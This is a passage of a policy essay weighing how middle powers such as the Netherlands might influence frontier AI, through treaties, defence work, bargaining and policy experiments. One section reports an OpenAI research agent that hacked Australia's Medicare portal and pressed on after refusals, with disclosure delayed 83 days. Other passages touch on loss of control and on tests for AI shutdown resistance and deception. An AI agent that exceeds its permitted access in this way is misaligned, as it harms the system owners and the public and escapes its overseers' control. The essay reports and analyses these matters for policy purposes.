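|---|---|---|
| European Union | 22 | 450 |
| United Kingdom | 4.2 | 70 |
| Japan | 4.4 | 123 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 52 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 42 |
| Australia | 1.9 | 28 |
| Total | about 37 | about 765 |
| Share of the world | 30 percent | 9 percent |
| Needed to activate | 24.7 | 1,660 |

The group passes the GDP test comfortably but has less than half the population it needs. Its share of GDP falls to roughly 23 percent at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) uses this measure to weight most domestic economic data for groups of countries, so a treaty would have to specify which GDP measure it meant.

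The group is about 900 million people short. India, with nearly 1.5 billion people, could fill the gap alone and would raise the total to about 27 percent of the world's population. Without India, the group needs at least four more countries. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have about a billion people and would bring the total to roughly 21 percent.

The EU is almost as hard to replace. India and the five other rich countries have a combined economy of only about $19 trillion, so they would still need at least two of the largest EU members. The world economy outside the United States ($31.8 trillion) and China ($20.6 trillion, according to Farming Portal's *The World's Largest Economies in 2026*) is worth about $71 trillion, and the coalition needs more than a third of that. EU sanctions also require the agreement of all 27 members, so one government could keep the EU from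 joining in the escalating penalties even after the EU had joined the coalition.

These sums make the 20 percent thresholds look harder to meet than they sound. Joining the treaty would restrict India, Indonesia or Nigeria's access to American and Chinese AI, so any of them would probably ask for a lot in return. The population test mainly adds legitimacy. It adds little economic pressure, because the six rich members already have the money and, through the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, a good part of the chip supply chain. A treaty without the test could start sooner, but it would look like a group of rich countries deciding which technology everyone else may have.

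### Starting with the superpowers

The main alternative reverses the order, with the United States and China leading a treaty from the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, propose this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lasting halt therefore has to cover every country, but they think the United States and China could bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that refused.

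The draft is much more specific about what would stop. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and in California's law, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these could let developers make more capable models with the same amount of computing. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, though other states with particular leverage over AI could join them.

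The two plans are more compatible than their first steps suggest. The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal cites the verification articles in MIRI's draft as a system its coalition could press others to join. Both plans also allow force as a last resort. MIRI's *Summary* describes a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The plans differ in who would threaten whom. Two superpowers could plausibly enforce a ban on a small state that broke it, whereas a middle-power coalition would have to threaten countries far stronger than any of its members.

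MIRI's order avoids that problem by assuming agreement between Washington and Beijing, which is the hardest thing to get. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on another plan from July that also relies on a "verified slowdown" by the two countries and would stretch development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If this order is right, the decisive persuasion happens in the two capitals, which strengthens the previous section's case for working there. The civil servant in The Hague could still prepare the Netherlands to join, for example by working out how inspectors could track Dutch chipmaking machines.

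An outsider might be able to propose a treaty to halt the AI race even if it could not enforce one. In a conference wargame, the teams playing the United States and China spent most of their time sabotaging each other, and the developers mostly ignored the EU team's rules. Near the end, the EU team announced such a treaty, and both superpower teams signed it. One game is very weak evidence about real governments, because players risk nothing by signing, but it illustrates a role that smaller states could play without an embargo.

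### Whether the coalition would hold

A country without a frontier developer can ban frontier training at home, as the coalition asks, and keep using ordinary AI with little harm to its own companies. France and Canada would be harder hit, because a limit as low as MIRI's would probably affect Mistral and Cohere. The trade restrictions would do members more harm. While the United States stayed outside the coalition, members would be restricting their own access to American AI services, much as Washington did to them in June. Chip companies would lose their biggest customers. Washington could also retaliate against members' own exports, because some American export rules, as Brookings notes, cover semiconductor equipment made abroad with American technology.

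The United States could approach coalition members separately. It could offer one of them a trade deal, a security guarantee or early access to the best models, and that member would still benefit from any restraint the others achieved. In a similar deal, according to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence in return for advanced American models and huge investment in data centres. Chatham House calls it a valued partner and "not a vassal state". That is fair today, but the Vassal's Wager is about how a patron behaves once it no longer needs partners.

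For any one member, staying is worthwhile if

Δr × L + F > C + W

where Δr is the amount by which its own membership lowers the risk, L is the harm it expects from a catastrophe, F is the penalty for leaving, C is the cost of staying and W is whatever a superpower offers it to leave. For Estonia, Δr is close to zero, so it has good reason to let others carry the burden. India is in a different position, because the six rich members without it have only 9 percent of the world's people. It might see more reason to stay, but it could also demand large concessions for doing so.

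Supporters of the proposal accept that bilateral pressure is a serious problem and that its first version did not address it. One remedy they suggest is to raise F by imposing very heavy penalties on members that defect. They also think that W would have little appeal to a government that sincerely believed even a successful American superintelligence would end its independence. They concede that more superficial motives could be easy to break. Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good*, argues from history that these countries lack the shared ideology to sustain a deeper movement. A shared fear might take the place of ideology, but only if governments as different as those of Germany, India and Nigeria felt it at about the same time.

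The two organisations say that the plan's effectiveness "depends critically on timing". If countries adopt the treaty early, diplomatic and economic pressure may be enough. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete isolation may not stop it. That would leave only the more extreme measures, which are the least credible part of the plan. But governments are most likely to sign after AI has visibly become dangerous, and the superpowers could take the same evidence as a sign that they are close to winning.

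Treaties can also be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to come into force after it opened for signature in 1993. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took less than two, but both superpowers of the time backed it. If the next three to five years are the decisive period, a coalition starting from nothing probably could not negotiate a treaty, bring it into force and escalate in time.

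### Leicht's objection

Leicht thinks the proposal is honest about what it would take to stop a superpower from outside, and that these requirements show the project is hopeless. He argues that the strategy requires full commitment with no way to back out, and that the rewards for defecting are large. Middle-power governments are short of money and anxious about their standing, so he thinks asking them to risk both for a global mission is "an outright impossible sell".

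Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. If the proposal became prominent in AI safety advocacy, Americans could reasonably see it as a plan to regulate their economy without their voters' consent. Officials in middle powers would stop trusting advocates who seemed willing to sacrifice the national interest, even on subjects where those advocates could have helped, such as protection against criminals who use AI. According to Reed, Leicht wants allied democracies not to seek a halt but to build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

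The best reply is that joining the coalition is in a country's national interest if the coalition's premise is true and every path through the race ends in catastrophe or permanent dependence on the winner. Leicht himself thinks that middle powers might try to halt AI development if they felt threatened enough. He says that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage" and that using it would be economically suicidal, but that they may come to feel they have no choice. If they do, a treaty with agreed limits and a way out would be better than an embargo improvised in a panic. Governments would also give up fairly little by preparing a treaty, because the trade measures do not begin until both thresholds are met.

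This is a good argument for having a draft ready. It is a much weaker argument that enough governments would sign, since India or four other large developing countries would have to accept the premise along with most of Europe. The damage Leicht describes would also come early, because the plan would cause offence as soon as it became well known, while its benefits depend on activation. The civil servant in The Hague could avoid most of that damage by working on a narrower commitment, such as a Dutch promise to join a verified halt if the United States and China agreed to one. That promise would threaten nobody and would also be useful under MIRI's plan. If she campaigned for the embargo and the self-defence clause instead, she would risk the standing with ministers that makes her useful.

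## The case for helping smaller states prepare for AI built elsewhere

Leicht rejects the coalition, but he still wants advocates in smaller countries who worry about catastrophic risk to help their governments cope with the AI that American and Chinese developers release. For the civil servant in The Hague, this would mean deployment-focused work, which is policy meant to change how the Netherlands uses AI built elsewhere and protects itself against it.

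The value of this work does not depend on q, the chance that a Dutch policy affects frontier development, because the Dutch government can secure its own hospitals whatever OpenAI does. But most of the benefit could stay in the Netherlands, and how much the work lowers global risk depends on how much of the benefit reaches other countries.

### Leicht's four reasons

Leicht expects criminals who use AI to do some of their earliest and worst damage in middle powers. Many of these countries are rich enough to be worth attacking, and their governments pay less attention to AI than Washington does, so they may build defences too late. He also thinks fear of misuse would be more useful in Europe than in the United States, where worried politicians might try to regulate the models. In his view, the EU can't do that, so its leaders would have to pay for defences, which would also benefit other countries.

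He also worries about tax. If AI replaces many American workers, Congress can tax the developers and support the people who lose their jobs. If it replaces Dutch workers, much of the money they used to earn goes to American companies that the Dutch government cannot tax as easily. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht describes the worst version, in which a country loses its automatable jobs but adopts little AI itself. It then has neither the revenue to pay for welfare nor the productivity gains to offset the loss. He regards a 3 percent difference in growth as tolerable and one above 10 percent as existential. Over ten years, an economy that gains 3 percent a year on another builds a lead of about a third, while a gain of 10 percent a year produces a lead of about 160 percent.

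The difference in taxing power is probably smaller than this suggests. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a 2.5 percent levy on the revenue of AI companies, large cloud providers and data centre operators. Australia could collect it from data centres on its soil and perhaps on sales to its residents, but it would struggle to tax what a developer earns abroad by replacing Australian exports.

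Leicht's third reason is that uneven adoption could start wars. A government may attack while it has a temporary advantage from AI, or because it is falling behind and expects the gap to widen. Such wars could damage supply chains or the fragile peace between the United States and China. A desperate government might also sabotage data centres, or accept Chinese AI infrastructure on terms that make it dependent for decades.

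Finally, he thinks governments that understand AI will make fewer such mistakes. His main example is the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. It put India in the second tier and split EU members between tiers, which threatened the members' plans for joint computing projects. Yet Leicht saw no meaningful public reaction from the countries affected. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, knew what it wanted and negotiated an export deal that the framework would have prevented, which helped persuade the Trump administration to scrap the framework. Leicht wants safety advocates to help write national AI strategies even if this makes governments less interested in safety regulation in the short run.

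### Defence, economic strategy and access

Leicht favours speeding up defensive technology so that it arrives before dangerous capabilities spread. In cybersecurity, that could mean replacing old government systems and using AI to find their flaws. For biological threats, a government could monitor wastewater for new pathogens or require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Europe and parts of East Asia are already rearming, so money may be available. Leicht advises presenting these projects as national defence, because no government wants to pay for technology meant to let American developers go faster.

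Economic strategy is mostly about adopting AI. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested tying particular domestic industries to American AI development in ways that benefit both sides. Dutch chipmaking is an easy example, but most countries have nothing so valuable to offer.

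Smaller states' preparations won't work without access to good models. *The Awareness Gap* predicted that after restricting chips, Washington might restrict where companies can host frontier models or who can use them over the internet. The June order to cut off Anthropic's foreign users restricted who could use its models. According to Reed, Leicht questioned in a later interview whether a country without frontier AI would still be sovereign, since a dominant power could demand land or a military base and the country would have no economic leverage to refuse.

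Leicht says that few people combine geopolitical knowledge with a serious view of advanced AI, and that even fewer organisations will employ them. He wants funders to create such organisations, and mentorship programmes to accept people who want to work on their own country's strategy. A Canadian who read his essay had thought that every way to contribute led to a competitive American job, and found an alternative in this proposal. The civil servant in The Hague already has a job in which she can work on her own country's strategy. But if Leicht is right that advocates easily lose officials' trust, she may be unable to combine this work with campaigning for a Dutch law on frontier models.

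### Davidson's bargain

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has proposed a plan for dealing with superintelligence that is based on access to AI. He assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, in American data centres and under American jurisdiction, and that the United States could then produce something like 99 percent of world output. He also thinks it is unclear whether China will build it first or win the industrial expansion that follows. The plan depends on both assumptions, because American AI has to be valuable enough to be worth bargaining for, and Washington has to be worried enough about China to give something in return for help.

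Middle powers would supply chips and give the United States diplomatic and military support. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. Davidson hopes that this alone would give them a good share of the gains. AI needs factories, workers, expertise and customers to produce anything, and most of these are outside the United States. If competition between developers also keeps prices down, much of the profit should go to the people who provide them.

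To make access harder to withdraw, a country could host data centres in return for guarantees, invest in the developers once they go public, or use their models so widely that withdrawing access would cost the developers a lot. Australia is trying a modest version of this. Its security agencies want developers to train models there so that the government gains "access and influence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI and Anthropic say the country would have to change its copyright laws to attract that investment, which might leave Australian writers and musicians worse off. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee wants agencies to have early access to any frontier model trained in the country. The committee also heard evidence that even close allies' export controls can cut off supply.

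The June order is a reason to doubt these guarantees, because a Dutch contract with Anthropic probably would not have kept the models available. Davidson's answer is to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses access. He admits this is far outside what politicians would now consider. Washington might not believe the threat, or might make separate deals with each country. A reader of Davidson's post asked whether middle powers would stay united if only some of them had much computing power.

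The bargain is also hard to enforce once the United States no longer needs help. Davidson suggests that allies demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise. Using one would be close to an act of war, so the plan shares some of the danger of the coalition's self-defence clause.

If the allies fall far behind anyway, Davidson's backup plan is to insist that superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush other countries. On an optimistic view, Americans could still get rich and would lose only the option of conquest. But the refusal binds them only if they cannot retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one, so they would have to hand over a great deal of power to AI permanently. Davidson compares verifying this to predicting who would win a civil war.

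He is also unsure how good stronger middle powers would be for the world. They could preserve democracy if the American system failed, and press both superpowers to slow down. They could also make war more likely, intensify the race and make biological weapons harder to control. Alerting them to the prospect of superintelligence might also speed up AI development.

Davidson does not recommend that smaller states build their own frontier models, whereas Leicht now wants a group of allied democracies to do so. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's honesty about the cost but warns that his essay could become a case for doing nothing. Leicht dismisses anything less ambitious as self-deception, and a government that cannot afford its share of $500 billion may decide not to try.

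### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. The agent, an internal model without public models' usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

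An OpenAI agent got the server behind Australia's Medicare web portal to carry out instructions without a password or private account. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The portal had refused some of its requests, but the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). It was possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

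OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review that followed its agents' attack on the technology company Hugging Face. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September. Albanese told the public five days later.

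Parliament had already set up a committee on AI on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). At its hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the company's response and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon also said that the company now monitored models in real time during training and had reported a later hack in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome compulsory incident reporting.

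On 10 November the Australian government promised a law and a new regulator. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly". The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review, including one to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Police have not opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that ministers expect to introduce the legislation in 2027.

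The committee's final report recommends embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees. It also recommends barring regulators from penalising companies on the basis of mandatory reports about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. This protection should encourage companies to report early, which OpenAI did not do.

It is hard to say how much of this the breach caused. The government had set up an Office of AI on 15 July to prepare national standards. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes standards for data centres' energy and water use and protection for creators' copyright. The breach may therefore have done more to add safety duties to a planned law than to start one.

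The episode supports Leicht's claim that rich middle powers are poorly prepared. It fits less well with his prediction that frightened governments outside the United States will invest in defence because they cannot regulate the models. Australia's most prominent response was a plan to regulate the developers, though it also put some effort into defence. The minister for government services asked for the portal's data to move to a safer platform, and the home affairs minister wanted to use AI to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

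### Which benefits cross borders

Biological defence has the strongest link to global risk. If Dutch wastewater monitoring detects an engineered virus early, every country has more time to respond. Some cybersecurity work also protects people everywhere, such as fixing widely used software, but upgrading one ministry's portal mostly protects that ministry. Leicht's argument also covers blackmail and fraud, which can be terrible for the victims without making a global catastrophe more likely. A government that responds to public fear may well spend most of its money on countering them.

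The argument about tax is the weakest of the four as an argument about catastrophic risk. Leicht thinks that anyone who takes AI risk seriously should care if millions of people end up destitute. They should, but poverty in the Netherlands would become a global catastrophe only if it led to something else, such as a government willing to start a war. Leicht cites the collapse of the Weimar Republic as a precedent. An economic adviser would therefore reduce catastrophic risk only by preventing poverty that would otherwise have radicalised a country powerful enough to endanger others.

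Preventing a war between major powers could lower global risk a great deal, so the argument about conflict has a high possible ΔR. It applies much more to states with dangerous rivals, such as South Korea or India, than to the Netherlands or New Zealand. It is also uncertain whether advising such states would make war less likely. Leicht's concern is uneven adoption, and an adviser who helps one rival adopt AI faster may widen the gap that frightens the other.

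Helping governments understand what AI can do has a similar problem, because they may then decide to join the race. Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria and largely agrees with Leicht, is more hopeful. He thinks a Nigerian policymaker who understands misuse and failures of oversight will protect citizens better and have more to contribute at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. But Nigeria is almost absent from many of the places where people make decisions about AI, so advisers there may need to get their government included in those discussions before they can improve what it says.

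### Loss of control of a model built abroad

If an American developer loses control of a superintelligence, the Dutch government's preparations may not make the Netherlands any safer. This is the main objection to Leicht's programme for anyone who thinks most of the risk comes from loss of control.

The Medicare breach was a very minor loss of control, and better security on the portal might have stopped it. But a more capable system could look for an easier target. Suppose it needs to get into any one of 100 suitable networks around the world, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of being open to it (invented figures). The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. If the Dutch government makes one of the networks completely secure, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁹⁹, still about 99.4 percent. Local security does more good if the damage depends on how many networks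 the system takes over, but even then, securing one of the 100 reduces the expected number taken over by only 1 percent.

Leicht would reply that the work also affects the conditions in which developers build these systems. Companies and governments are more likely to take care when they are not also dealing with a war or a chip embargo. A minister may also listen when an adviser who helped during a cyberattack recommends joining a verified halt. Leicht thinks middle powers might one day influence frontier development again if they first become strong by pursuing their own interests.

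This is plausible, but it takes time. The adviser has to earn the minister's trust, the country has to gain some influence, and the adviser then has to be willing to use up some of that trust on a global problem. If AI timelines are short, much of this may come too late.

Some people in middle powers still hope to influence developers. Participants at a meeting in Ottawa on the second International AI Safety Report thought that middle powers acting together could create an influential authority over AI companies, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, though someone there said that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. Oladimeji thinks that middle powers probably cannot stop the race but can determine "whether the landing is controlled or catastrophic". That claim is too strong for a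 superintelligence that escapes human control, but more reasonable for an engineered pandemic. In that case, the civil servant could do more for the world by working on early detection than on a Dutch AI strategy.

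## The case for trying policies and funding safety research in small states

Some people who work on catastrophic risk want small states to concentrate on work that other countries can benefit from as easily as they would from early warning of an engineered virus. Two examples are policies that work well enough for other governments to copy and safety research that anyone can use. Neither requires the Netherlands to put pressure on Washington or OpenAI, but the value of the policies still depends on q, because a copied policy lowers global risk only if someone with authority over frontier development copies it.

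### Small states as places to experiment

In 2021 five members of Effective Altruism Norway, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, argued that people choosing where to work on policy pay too much attention to a country's size. A Norwegian law has little direct effect on the world, but the Norwegian government could try out a policy with uncertain effects, and other governments could learn from the result. If the policy worked, campaigners in larger countries could cite it as a model, and Norwegian diplomats could promote it in international bodies.

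The group thought the Nordic countries, Singapore, Switzerland and New Zealand were good places for such experiments. A strong welfare state limits the harm if a policy fails. A capable civil service makes it more likely that any failure is due to the policy rather than the people carrying it out. Side effects should also be easier to predict in a simpler society (a Norwegian legal scholar told the group that American laws are 15 times as comprehensive as Norway's). The group added that politicians in small countries are easier to reach.

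Some evidence suggests that small countries can be influential abroad. Four of the first nine UN secretaries-general came from countries with fewer than 11 million people, and a commission led by Norway's Gro Harlem Brundtland spread the idea of sustainable development. In 2014 Norway's foreign ministry agreed to fund the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, which would in return press American officials to double spending on an aid programme. This last example is somewhat weaker support for the argument, because Norway got its influence by paying people in Washington, which a foundation can do directly.

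An earlier essay, *Longtermist reasons to work for innovative governments*, suggested choosing which governments to work for by their willingness to experiment. One idea it proposed testing is a regulatory market for AI safety, in which government-licensed private regulators compete to oversee companies.

Norway cannot test every AI policy, however. Nobody trains frontier models there, so a rule about how to train them would apply to no one. A small state can more easily experiment with incident reporting, audits and the systems its own agencies buy. In one promising example, the Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies, under a 2026 assessment framework, to assess whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found tests of whether people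 can stop or override a system in only one other, India. If officials in Sydney find a practical way to run these tests, other governments could adopt it at little cost.

### How policies spread

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to others. *Policy diffusion theory, evidence-informed public health, and public health political science* (Fundytus, Santamaria-Plaza and McLaren, 2023) describes five ways it can happen. A government may copy a policy because it has seen good results elsewhere (learning), or because doing so is respectable, whether or not the policy works (imitation, which the paper calls emulation). It may also copy the policy to gain an economic advantage or avoid a disadvantage (competition). Another government may use threats or incentives to get it to adopt the policy (coercion), or its own citizens may learn about another country's policy and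 demand it at home (social contagion).

Norway cannot coerce the United States. Competition between countries could easily weaken regulation, because a government that fears losing developers to a more permissive country has a reason to loosen its own rules. The Norwegian group relied mainly on imitation, which it described as poorer countries copying richer ones with better social outcomes. Kenya might copy a Norwegian rule for that reason, but the US Congress is unlikely to copy Norway to look more developed.

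Learning is more promising, but it depends on visible results. A former official who commented on the earlier essay said that colleagues considering a major new policy would ask what other countries did. He thought evidence that a style of policing had cut crime would be more likely to persuade other countries than a claim that some reform might improve the world in a hundred years. This is a serious problem for policies on catastrophic risk. If Norway passed a rule and then went ten years without an AI catastrophe, nobody could tell whether the rule had helped, since nearly every other country would probably have avoided one too.

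Some policies produce results sooner. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a government that made such reporting compulsory could check whether the delays got shorter. Australia's planned law may provide such a test after 2027.

Fundytus and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of how public health policies spread, and 34 of them found diffusion. That number probably overstates how common diffusion is, because the review included only research that applied diffusion theory, and journals tend to prefer positive results. Only 11 of the studies looked at diffusion between countries. According to the review's table, 7 of those 11 found ordinary diffusion, compared with 23 of the 28 studies within countries. One international study found that countries took longer to adopt AIDS programmes as more of their neighbours adopted them. Only five of the 39 studies discussed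 the role of scientific evidence, so it is unclear how often governments adopt a policy because it worked elsewhere.

### Smoke-free districts in Indonesia

The Norwegian group gave three historical examples. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and then pushed other countries to do the same, but it was the leading naval power of its time and used a good deal of coercion. Women in the United States won the vote in several western states before they won it nationally, but that policy spread within one country. The third example, from Indonesia, has the best data.

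*Progress of smoke-free policy adoption at district level in Indonesia* (2019) used policy documents from 2004 to 2015 to show that 143 of 510 districts had restricted smoking in public places by 2015. In a logistic regression, the odds of adopting a policy were about twice as high for districts with an adjacent district that already had one (odds ratio 2.02, 95 percent confidence interval 1.26 to 3.23).

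An odds ratio of 2.02 means that the odds roughly doubled, not the probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a district with a 20 percent chance of adopting has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 2.02 gives odds of about 0.505, or a probability of 34 percent.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to the neighbours' example. Rich districts had 3.28 times the odds of poor ones, and densely populated districts had 6.57 times the odds of sparsely populated ones. Districts with high tobacco production had about a third of the odds of those with none. Adjacent districts are often alike in these respects, so they might adopt similar policies even if neither paid attention to the other.

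The national government also intervened in the middle of the period, with a 2012 regulation that required smoke-free areas in every district, though local authorities had to pass their own laws to create them (University of Sydney, *Why has it been difficult to create smoke free areas in Indonesia*, 2024). *Geographic distribution, socio-economic disparity and policy determinants of smoke-free policy adoption* (Wahidin, Hidayat and colleagues, 2020) found that the rate of adoption was up to 7.8 times higher after the regulation, and that 345 of 514 districts eventually had a policy. It also found that districts were 3.2 times more likely to adopt if their province had a regulation, whereas the earlier study found the opposite, with an odds ratio of 0.19. Because the two studies disagree this much about provinces, the estimate for neighbours also deserves some caution.

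Even if the 2.02 figure is right, it is very weak evidence about how much Norway would influence the United States. Indonesian districts share a national government that told all of them to act. Their officials work under the same constitution, have similar powers and mostly follow the same national news. An American senator has much less reason to know what Norway has done, and no higher authority will tell Congress to catch up. The study supports the general idea that governments influence each other, but we can't use it to estimate q.

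A policy can also spread without doing much good. Septiono (2021), in *Tobacco control policies and youth smoking in Indonesia*, found no consistent link between districts' policies and how much people smoked.

### AI rules copied across borders

There is some direct evidence about AI, mostly on the EU's AI Act. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that the act is having a similar effect abroad to the EU's data protection law, which many countries used as a model. It also describes worries that such rules fit badly in countries with different social norms and less capacity for enforcement. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), however, says that few governments have emulated the European regime.

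Schwab and colleagues help reconcile these claims by examining individual provisions. Other governments have adopted the EU's category of high-risk systems, which depends on what people use a system for. No other jurisdiction in their sample has adopted by name the category of general-purpose models, the part of the act aimed at frontier developers. South Korea comes closest, as the only one besides the EU that attaches duties to the properties of a model itself.

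Drafting a bill that copies foreign AI rules is also easier than passing it. An expert on Chile told Schwab and colleagues that the government's AI bill closely followed the EU act. Universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted mandatory duties for AI providers, but none of the bills had become law by the end of July.

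All these policies were copied from a bloc of 450 million people, so they are poor evidence that anyone would copy Norway. None of the governments that copied them was a superpower, either. The best candidate for a policy that a superpower copied from a smaller country is the government AI safety institute. The OECD describes the British institute as the model for later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Yet Britain and the United States both launched theirs in November 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* American officials may well have learned from the British taskforce set up a few months before the institute, but the two governments were working on the idea at nearly the same time.

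The institutes did spread quickly. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists nine countries and the EU as the first members of a network whose experts met a year after Britain launched its institute. But the EU's AI Office is the only evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample with the power to act on what it finds. Most governments copied the cheap and uncontroversial step of setting up a body that could study the models. They may likewise copy only the cheap and uncontroversial parts of any Norwegian policy that becomes popular.

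### Objections from readers, and the replies

One reader of the Norwegian group's argument thought the United States and China were more likely to copy their own states and provinces than to copy the Nordic countries. The group agreed that this was a valid point and that their reasoning could also support working in American states. They replied that some subjects, such as foreign policy, belong to national governments, and that a foreign example can sometimes motivate people more. As an example, they cited an American commercial that appealed to patriotism to get viewers to buy electric cars. Norway was far ahead, with electric models making up 54 percent of new vehicle sales in 2020.

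The reader's point is even stronger for frontier AI now than it was in 2021, because a congressional staffer looking for a model to copy could start with California's and New York's laws.

The same reader pointed out that the Nordic countries are unusually homogeneous, stable and trusting, so a policy that succeeds there may fail elsewhere. The authors compared their approach to investing in start-ups, where a company gets a little money at first and more if it does well. A government should likewise test a policy where conditions are easiest and then move to harder places, so that bad policies fail before much is spent on them. This works better for rejecting policies than for recommending them. If companies ignore a voluntary reporting scheme in Norway, there is little reason to expect more from them in a country with less trust. Even if they comply, an American official still has to find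 out whether American companies would.

The reader's last objection was about speed. The reader argued that anyone worried about how governments handle AI over the next decade or two should prefer working in the executive branch to writing laws, because executive decisions matter most and do not transfer from one country to another. The authors conceded that people concerned with "specific, urgent causes" might prefer more direct routes in the most important countries. That concession matters a great deal to anyone who expects the next three to five years to be decisive. Urgency aside, the authors still wanted the United States, China and the EU to remain the main focus, with small countries receiving a larger share than before.

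The Norwegian group noted that policies usually spread gradually at first, but that a shock can make many governments act at once. Laws requiring motorcycle helmets, for example, spread rapidly between American states. If an AI disaster made Congress want a reporting law quickly, it could find one with two years of Norwegian data more attractive than a new draft.

Someone in Washington would still have to know about the small country's policy. A reader of the earlier essay pointed out that people working in a small country may not know who is learning from their policies, and would need colleagues in the larger country. A foundation could pay for people in both countries, which the civil servant in The Hague cannot arrange alone. Another reader suggested mapping how likely a policy on each subject is to spread from each country to every other. The Norwegian authors agreed that this would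 matter a lot for the value of their approach, but doubted that the data were good enough. Without something like this map, any estimate of q for a Norwegian policy is mostly a guess.

### Research that anyone can use

Funding research avoids this uncertainty, because other governments can benefit from the research without copying the decision to fund it. Stefan Schubert, a researcher associated with effective altruism, has argued that a country's size matters more for some kinds of policy than for others. Only a few large, rich countries have, or are likely to have, technologies such as nuclear weapons and cutting-edge AI, so the value of influencing a government's decisions about them may grow faster than the country's size. Vaccine research benefits everyone no matter who pays for it, so the value of influencing a government's decisions about it probably grows only in proportion to the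 country's size.

By this reasoning, $10 million from Norway buys as much useful research as $10 million from the United States, provided the researchers are equally good and publish their work. Norway has less to spend, but Schubert thinks lobbying a small government could do about as much good as lobbying the American one if the small government's budget is easier to influence. He warned that the argument was abstract and might leave out important considerations.

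A small country receives only a tiny share of the benefits of the research it funds, so its government may see little reason to pay for it. Schubert was not convinced by this argument, and a reply to him pointed out that Luxembourg, Norway, Sweden and Denmark give unusually large shares of their national income in foreign aid. The reply also cited Estonia, which at the time spent more on clean-energy research relative to its economy than any other country, although it produced only about 0.02 percent of the world's emissions. The total was still modest because Estonia's economy is so small.

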